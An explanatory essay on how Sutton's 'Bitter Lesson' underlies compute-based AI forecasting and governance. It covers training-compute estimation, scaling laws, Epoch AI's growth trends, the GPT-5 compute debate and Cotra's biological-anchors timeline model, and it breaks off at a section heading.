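# The bitter lesson as a premise of compute-based AI forecasting and governance

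## What Sutton's essay claims and what later arguments add to it

*The Bitter Lesson* is a two-page essay that Rich Sutton, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton argues that, over seventy years of AI research, methods that can make use of more computation have beaten methods into which researchers built their own knowledge of a problem. Many people who forecast AI, or who want to regulate it, start from a similar idea. Some use the price of the computation that advanced AI would need to estimate when it will arrive. Others propose to steer AI by controlling who gets the chips. In this field, *compute* means either the computation used to train or run an AI system or the hardware that supplies it. The essay supports these forecasts and proposals only as far as its actual claims go, and readers often take it to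 claim more than it does.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton's thesis is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that the cost of each unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, a trend he generalises from Moore's law, the two-year doubling in the power of computer chips. If the computation available to researchers were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict. He thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system until it makes poor use of extra computation.

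Search and learning seem to Sutton to be the two kinds of method that can make use of unlimited computation. A search program works through many possible moves or solutions, while a learning program adjusts itself from data or from its own play. His examples are chess (where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997), Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises researchers to build in the means of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered.

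Chess supports Sutton's thesis less clearly than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, discusses the example in his notes on the essay. He points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million positions a second but judged them by about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that began with only the rules and learned by playing itself, fits the thesis much better. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. If he is right, a mixture of knowledge and search can be the best choice for decades before the general method wins. The thesis then depends heavily on the word "ultimately", which Nielsen complains could mean five years or a hundred.

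Sutton's essay gives forecasters no dates, quantities of compute or policies. It also doesn't compare compute with better general methods, which is the omission readers most easily miss. Sutton compares general methods only with hand-built knowledge. A new learning algorithm that gets twice as much out of the same hardware is a product of human ingenuity, but it is consistent with the lesson. Brent Buckner, a reader of the economics site Econlib, commented under an article about the essay in February 2026 that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. Many readers nonetheless reduced the essay to the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which implies that the only work left is to gather more chips and data. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient machine learning, disputes the slogan but leaves open whether the mistake was Sutton's or his readers'. It was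 mostly the readers', though Sutton invited it by calling the leveraging of computation "the only thing that matters in the long run".

Compute-based arguments also predate Sutton's essay by at least a year. In March 2018, Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described hardware as a point of control for policy, because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor than software or data. In May, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. By July, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) had asked what would happen if the compute used in experiments kept growing at that rate.

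OpenAI also explains the growth differently from Sutton, who attributes it to the falling price of computation. In OpenAI's account, better hardware for the price played a part, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The price of computation can keep falling whatever a single laboratory decides, but spending can't keep rising once the money runs out. Falling prices alone therefore don't justify projecting OpenAI's trend forward.

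### Five claims

The arguments that link compute to forecasts and policy contain at least five separate claims:

- *Method claim*: general methods that exploit more compute beat hand-built knowledge in the long run.
- *Driver claim*: growth in compute is the main cause of AI progress.
- *Proxy claim*: the compute used to train a model is a good indicator of what it can do.
- *Timing claim*: advanced AI arrives at about the time when the compute to train it becomes affordable.
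- *Lever claim*: whoever controls access to compute can control who builds advanced AI, and when.

Sutton makes only the method claim. Someone can accept it and reject the driver claim, which also requires that compute has contributed more to progress than better general algorithms and better data have. Sutton's histories cannot establish that. In speech recognition, for example, the winning side had both more computation and a new statistical method, and the outcome alone does not show how much each contributed. In *AI and Compute*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote cautiously that demand for computing power had driven breakthroughs "to a significant extent".

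OpenAI's figures show why the contributions of ideas and compute are hard to separate. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appears in an appendix of notable results that needed only modest compute. OpenAI estimates that training the paper's model took nearly 900 times less compute than training a production translation system in the main list. Later developers needed enormous amounts of compute to make the transformer more than a good translation method, but that compute would have achieved less without the transformer's design.

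### Counting operations

The remaining claims are stated using a unit called the *FLOP*, which is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Neural networks spend almost all of their working time on these operations. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, compares the amount of work, measured in FLOP, to the distance of a journey. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of the vehicle, which determines how long the journey takes. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, and *inference compute* is the number used to run it afterwards, including any longer reasoning during use.

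For most language models a short rule gives the training compute. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token that the model processes. That makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D training tokens the total is therefore

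C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need almost nineteen years to do this, and a thousand of them in parallel would need about a week. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They put that budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule's estimate for Chinchilla is about 2% high. Its estimate for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, is about 12% low. Both estimates are close enough for comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten. The rule holds for *dense* models, which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts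 models route each token through only part of the network, so using their total parameter count would overstate the compute.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The error in question is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with model size and data well chosen for the budget, the loss follows

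L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the depth and width of the network made little difference. The exponent is small, so returns diminish quickly. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

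The scaling law found by Kaplan and colleagues is better evidence for the importance of compute than anything in Sutton's essay, because it quantifies the improvement from added compute. But it covers only one family of methods. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of the transformer and compared it with little else, so their law cannot show how much of the field's progress came from the transformer itself.

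They also expected the law to fail at some point. Text has a certain unpredictability that no model can remove, and their equations for data and for compute contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. What gave way first was their advice on how to spend a budget. They had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways: by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, by training models of different sizes on fixed budgets, and by fitting the formula

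L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of the text, the middle term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last term is the penalty for limited training data. All three estimates indicated that size and data should grow about equally, each by roughly 3.2 times when the budget grows tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller. The corrected split can also change with the quality of the data, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

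Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice, and its results also test the proxy claim. It used the same training compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On a selection of tasks from BIG-bench, another broad test, they scored 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The developers also changed the optimiser and the tokeniser, so the new split between size and data may not explain the whole gap. That hardly matters for the proxy claim, because two models from one laboratory with equal training compute still differed by 7.6 points on MMLU.

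The driver claim could easily hold despite this, because it concerns the whole field over years. The proxy claim concerns particular models, and also assumes that developers turn compute into ability at similar rates. Analysts who doubt that assumption can switch to *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches a given loss with half the operations, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. Such gains are called *algorithmic progress*. But switching to effective compute gives up much of the proxy's appeal. OpenAI recommended watching compute because people can count it, whereas algorithmic innovation and data are hard to track, and calculating effective compute requires an estimate of the algorithms' efficiency.

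### From prediction error to abilities

A model with a low loss predicts text well, but it may still be unable to prove a theorem or find a fault in a program. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Researchers have since tried to fit scaling laws directly to task performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled the existing data and found that task performance stayed close to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, while others get worse, and some of those later recover. Choosing the metric carefully removes part of this irregularity.

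*LLMs on the Line* (2025) showed that a model's loss on its training text and its loss on test tasks follow a regular curve, and that the choice of training data largely determines which curve. As long as the data stay the same, training loss remains a good guide to ability even when the architecture, tokeniser and scale change. A developer who knows its own data can therefore predict a good deal from small experiments. Outsiders, who rely most on the proxy claim, can predict much less if they know only the developer's FLOP count.

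### From compute to dates and to control

The timing claim usually concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world would match that of the industrial revolution. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much training compute would be enough, what compute will cost and how much buyers will spend on it, and how fast algorithmic progress will lower the requirement. A scaling law for loss does not give the amount of compute required, since no one knows what loss would correspond to an industrial revolution. The forecaster must also assume that nothing else runs short. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best use of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be to train a model of 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as much text as Chinchilla had. The compute for such a run could become affordable before that much text exists.

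The slower the growth trend a forecaster chooses, the more an error in the required amount of compute shifts the predicted date. Suppose the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. If affordable compute doubles every two years, as with Moore's law, the predicted date is twenty years too early. With OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, it is less than three years too early, but the gap can grow to decades if growth slows.

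The lever claim does not depend on the timing claim, because a government could think the date unknowable and still want some control over the chips. *Compute governance*, the subject of Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), means using access to compute, or knowledge of its use, to steer or restrict AI development. One of its tools is the *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A threshold depends on the proxy claim, because it treats the number of operations as a sign of what the model might do. Outright control of access instead requires compute to be useful, scarce enough for a few parties to withhold, and hard to replace. Published algorithms are useful too, but they give nobody control because anyone can copy them. If a developer without chips can get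 the same ability from a better algorithm, or from a model that somebody else has trained, withholding chips can only delay that developer.

Sutton's reasoning creates a problem for the lever claim. He expected the cost of computation to keep falling exponentially, and he argued that general methods prove most effective because of this fall. Falling costs also mean that more people can afford any fixed amount of compute each year. If prices halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years.

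## Tracking training compute as a measure of AI progress

Analysts have kept a record of the compute used to train individual models, so they can check how much of the growth in compute came from falling prices. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez started the modern record in 2018 with OpenAI's *AI and compute*. They wanted a quantity that people could count, and they chose the compute used to train a single model. They thought this was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

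People who track AI progress also value compute because its growth has been steady. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) called this growth "astonishingly regular" and treated compute as a proxy for progress, citing Sutton's essay among other works on scale. When OpenAI extended its record back to 1959, it found that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on the compute researchers used.

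Steady growth in compute doesn't guarantee steady growth in results, though. In a reply to OpenAI, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, said people should not be quick to take OpenAI's compute trend as a sign that dramatically more capable systems are coming soon. It pointed to the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending grew exponentially while the pace of drug development stayed steady. Compute could likewise grow because each advance requires more of it than the last.

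### Estimating the compute behind a model

Some developers publish a model's training compute. When they don't, analysts mostly use one of two methods. They can count operations, starting from the number needed to run one training example through the network. As in the 6 × N × D rule for language models, they multiply this by three to include the correction of errors, then by the number of examples and by the number of passes through the data. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

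training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, after delays from memory and the network connecting the chips.

OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that many people regard as the start of the deep-learning boom. University of Toronto researchers trained it in 2012 on two graphics chips for five to six days. Assuming 33% utilisation of each chip's peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, OpenAI estimated the total at about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations (1.2 million images, 90 passes, about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image) gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two results are close, but AlexNet's developers had reported nearly all the information needed to make these estimates.

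Utilisation is often a guess. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of more than 2,700 AI models. Sevilla and his co-authors often assumed 10%, according to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of their paper. Two careful analysts could therefore produce compute estimates that differ by a factor of three or more for the same chips running for the same time. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so it counts a 16-bit operation on a recent chip the same as a 32-bit operation on an older one.

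Epoch AI sometimes knows neither the architecture of a closed model nor the hardware used to train it. It then uses a third method, which fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models with known compute and estimates the compute that would match the closed model's scores. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The method assumes that compute predicts performance, so its results can't serve as evidence for the proxy claim. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

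Epoch AI grades each estimate by whether it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4 is in the least certain group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI lists it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend across hundreds of models and twelve orders of magnitude, provided that they aren't all in the same direction. They matter much more for comparing two models or deciding whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

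### How fast training compute has grown

Amodei and Hernandez, at OpenAI, used 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Training compute rose about 300,000-fold between those two, in line with the 3.4-month doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and fitted three trends. They also report that Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled.

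| Source | Models covered | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's systems and seven later ones | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 "regular-scale" systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 "large-scale" systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

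If training compute was actually doubling every 5.7 months, rather than every 3.4 months as OpenAI estimated, projecting OpenAI's trend forward for ten years would overestimate compute by a factor of nearly 20,000.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of period and models. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. They offer two explanations for the slower growth afterwards. A single trend may have slowed somewhat after 2017, or a few rich companies may have broken away in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, and begun training models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. In the second case, OpenAI would have fitted one trend line to two groups of models. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation because the single trend failed to predict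 what happened after 2017 and the largest projects had clearly moved to a different level of funding.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their large-scale group partly reflects their own judgement. They first picked its members by looking at the graph, then found a statistical rule that would make much the same selection. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 enlarges the group by more than half but only raises the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slower growth of the biggest models doesn't depend much on the cut-off. It is less certain that those models form a separate category, and the researchers say they are not confident of it.

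The measured growth in training compute also depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times less. The gap may come from whether the estimates include generating the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, which takes far more computation than learning from them. Lyzhov inferred a stall because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current figures, the ratio is nearly 500. The revision affects OpenAI's own trend less. OpenAI's figure for Google's 2016 translation system agrees with Epoch AI's, and the rise from AlexNet to that system implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

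Later estimates are close to the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for regular-scale models. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI gives growth of 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 times in the regression below it, which covers 428 models. A late-2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the newest rate, for frontier language models alone, as 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. In July, Epoch AI gave the same rate with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Fifteen years of growth at a nearly constant rate supports the trackers' claim that growth is regular. Individual models still vary widely around the trend, and publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in (logarithmic) training compute in the regression.

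### Where the growth came from

Growth of 4.55 times a year, midway between Epoch AI's two figures, amounts to a rise of roughly 350 million times over thirteen years. Suppose that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2 to 2.5 years. Over the same thirteen years it then rises by a factor of between

2^(13 / 2.5) ≈ 37 and 2^(13 / 2) ≈ 90

Dividing 350 million by these numbers leaves a factor of roughly 4 million to 10 million to be explained by bigger budgets, longer training runs and all other causes. Even if performance per dollar had grown throughout at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI finds since 2023, chips would have improved about 180-fold, which still leaves a factor of about 2 million.

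If a laboratory had kept to AlexNet's budget for thirteen years, falling prices alone would have let it afford a training run of between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2025. GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The largest run that Epoch AI lists for 2025, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The causes of compute growth multiply together, so it is fairer to compare them on a logarithmic scale. Compute rose by about 8.5 orders of magnitude, and cheaper chips account for 1.6 to 2 of those, or about a fifth. Epoch AI's recent estimates have training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and compute 5-fold, so a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, which is again about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

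Sutton's stated reason, the falling price of computation, therefore explains only a small part of the rise in training compute. Prices may also have mattered indirectly, since companies might never have multiplied their budgets if a dollar still bought only as much computation as in 2012. But with Moore's law alone, training compute would have kept growing at close to its pre-2010 rate.

The other sources of growth can also run out. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This overlaps with spending, because a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long also pays for twice the chip-time. The length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could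 compensate by buying more chips, but Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs is growing by 5 times a year. If both trends continue, the biggest runs will need a larger share of the world's new chips every year. Epoch AI nonetheless expects its main trends to last until 2030.

### GPT-5 and the proxy claim

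Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the online publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no exact figure for GPT-5 but concludes that it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier and which Epoch AI estimates used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

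Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers divide their compute. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, in *pre-training*, and is then adapted to the tasks users want, in *post-training*. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve a model's reasoning by spending more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

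OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that size would have required more experiments and more specially prepared data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

A defender of the proxy claim can answer that GPT-4.5 did as well as its compute predicted. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a curve to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, presumably using much the same methods. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it scored on or above the curve. So more compute still seems to improve ability when the method stays the same, but OpenAI changed the method with GPT-5.

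Another defence is to count all the compute used to develop a model. The trends above cover only the final training run, because developers rarely report the rest. Yet most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total behind GPT-5 was probably higher than the total behind GPT-4.5. Counting all development compute restores the link between compute and progress for the company as a whole, but trackers lose the countable number that made compute attractive to them. Even for the final run, it is unclear what to include. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's compute too, much as with AlphaGo Zero's games.

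GPT-5 also fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs kept growing. Meanwhile, the best models improved faster than before. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which a count of training operations leaves out.

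Epoch AI expected the slowdown in training compute to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total, and tripling it again would then nearly triple total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but no public estimate of training compute has come to light for it or any other closed frontier model of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Public information can't establish whether developers trained models that large without disclosing it or growth slowed.

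Epoch AI has begun to track companies as well as models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates can show that a company is using more compute, but not how many operations were used to train a particular model.

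## Timeline models that date advanced AI by its compute cost

Records of training compute show how much developers have used, but forecasting a date for advanced AI also requires knowing how much would be enough. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated this by comparing the training of an AI model with the computation in human brains and in the evolution that produced them. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI and wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would put more money into work on AI risk and back particular institutions and methods. If the technology was at least 30 years away, reaching high-school students might do more good than talking to current researchers.

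Before Cotra, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power, projected the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000 or $10,000. Such forecasts tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they left out the large cost of finding a brain's "software", without which such a computer is little use. Her model estimates the cost of finding it by training.

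### Why affordability stands in for arrival

Cotra's forecast estimates when a developer could afford the compute to train a single *transformative model*. Many copies of this model, deployed throughout the economy, would have to speed up growth tenfold, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra doesn't claim that transformative AI will definitely take this form. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that affordability is a proxy concrete enough to produce a median date.

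Epoch AI, in a visual summary of Cotra's model, gives two reasons for basing the forecast on compute rather than another input. Many successful deep-learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Training compute had also grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. The growth comparison is weak evidence, because one input can grow faster than another without causing more of the progress. The 44-fold figure also covers savings on only one old task, since it measures how much less compute a later image-recognition network needed to match AlexNet.

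The date when the compute becomes affordable could also be too late or too early. Several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, might transform the economy before anyone could afford a single model that did so. Or the compute might become affordable while developers still lacked the data or the training environments. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, says this approach assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. He adds that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively hard. Cotra told Filan that these factors outside the model probably add less uncertainty than the model already contains. Its estimate of the required compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

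### A model ten times the size of a brain

Cotra assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Each fires roughly once a second, and on the central estimate each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP. Neurons also do some processing of their own, but there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so this processing would dominate the total only if each neuron used more than a thousand times as much compute as a synapse.

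Many people find this count too simple for such a mysterious organ and suspect that the brain does much more computation. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of this extra computation and found most of them implausible. Cotra accepts his conclusion but allows for a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

Cotra then compares a transformative model with a brain. The model might need only a tenth of the brain's compute because it needn't do everything a person can. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras, for example, have fewer megapixels than eyes and take more energy to make. Cotra thinks this inefficiency raises the compute needed by a couple of orders of magnitude, so she settles on a model ten times as large as the brain, running on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data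 as a person does in one second, or about three or four words for a language model.

A model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it used roughly as much computation per parameter as existing networks do. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and more than 4,000 times Chinchilla's parameter count.

### Six biological anchors

For four of her six estimates, which she calls *anchors*, Cotra calculates training compute as

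training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α, with α about 0.8, is the number of tries the model needs, which grows with its size. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A word or two is enough for a model learning to write grammatical English, but a model learning to plan research might have to work for months.

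Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She sets the horizon at one hour (3,600 seconds) and the model's size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 65 billion tries, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. Epoch AI now estimates about the same amount of compute for GPT-4.

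The horizon is the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Cotra's argument for a long horizon assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Human efficiency probably came from natural selection, which tested each change to the brain over a generation, so developers might need trials of similar length.

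They might avoid this in several ways. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also break long tasks into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Karnofsky says technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and he thinks it errs towards horizons that are too long.

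Cotra uses a toy calculation to show how much the compute requirement depends on the choice. She assumes that a fixed fraction of the training examples covers the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder covers the next shortest, and so on, from tasks of one second to tasks of 32 years. With a fraction of 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the fraction to 20% raises the horizon to 4.4 years and the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

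Cotra therefore uses three neural-network anchors with different horizons. The short one covers 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium one runs up to about 12 days, and the long one up to 32 years. The remaining anchors use other biological quantities:

- *Lifetime*: a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, mainly because models need so much more experience than children.
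- *Genome*: the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but still needs brain-like computation and a horizon of years. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She takes the anchor more seriously as a guide to how much of the training must involve long tasks.
- *Evolution*: about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s). Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP.

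The table gives her median requirement for each anchor, the weight she puts on that anchor, and how far she expects better algorithms to lower the requirement.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Room to fall, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 |
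| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 |
| None of these is enough | above 10⁴¹ | 10% | – | – |

Cotra raises the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP because no one had yet built transformative AI. She reasons that if a cheap training run could produce it, some company would already have paid for one. She gives almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduces the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and hardly affects the others.

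The weights are her own judgement. She is most confident that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and gives this a 90% probability. AlphaStar's entire training used less compute than she attributes to one second of animal evolution, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. She is least certain how to divide the 90% among the anchors, which she says depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. She puts 35% on the three anchors that need the least compute and 30% on the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of her combined distribution is near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

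### When someone could pay for it

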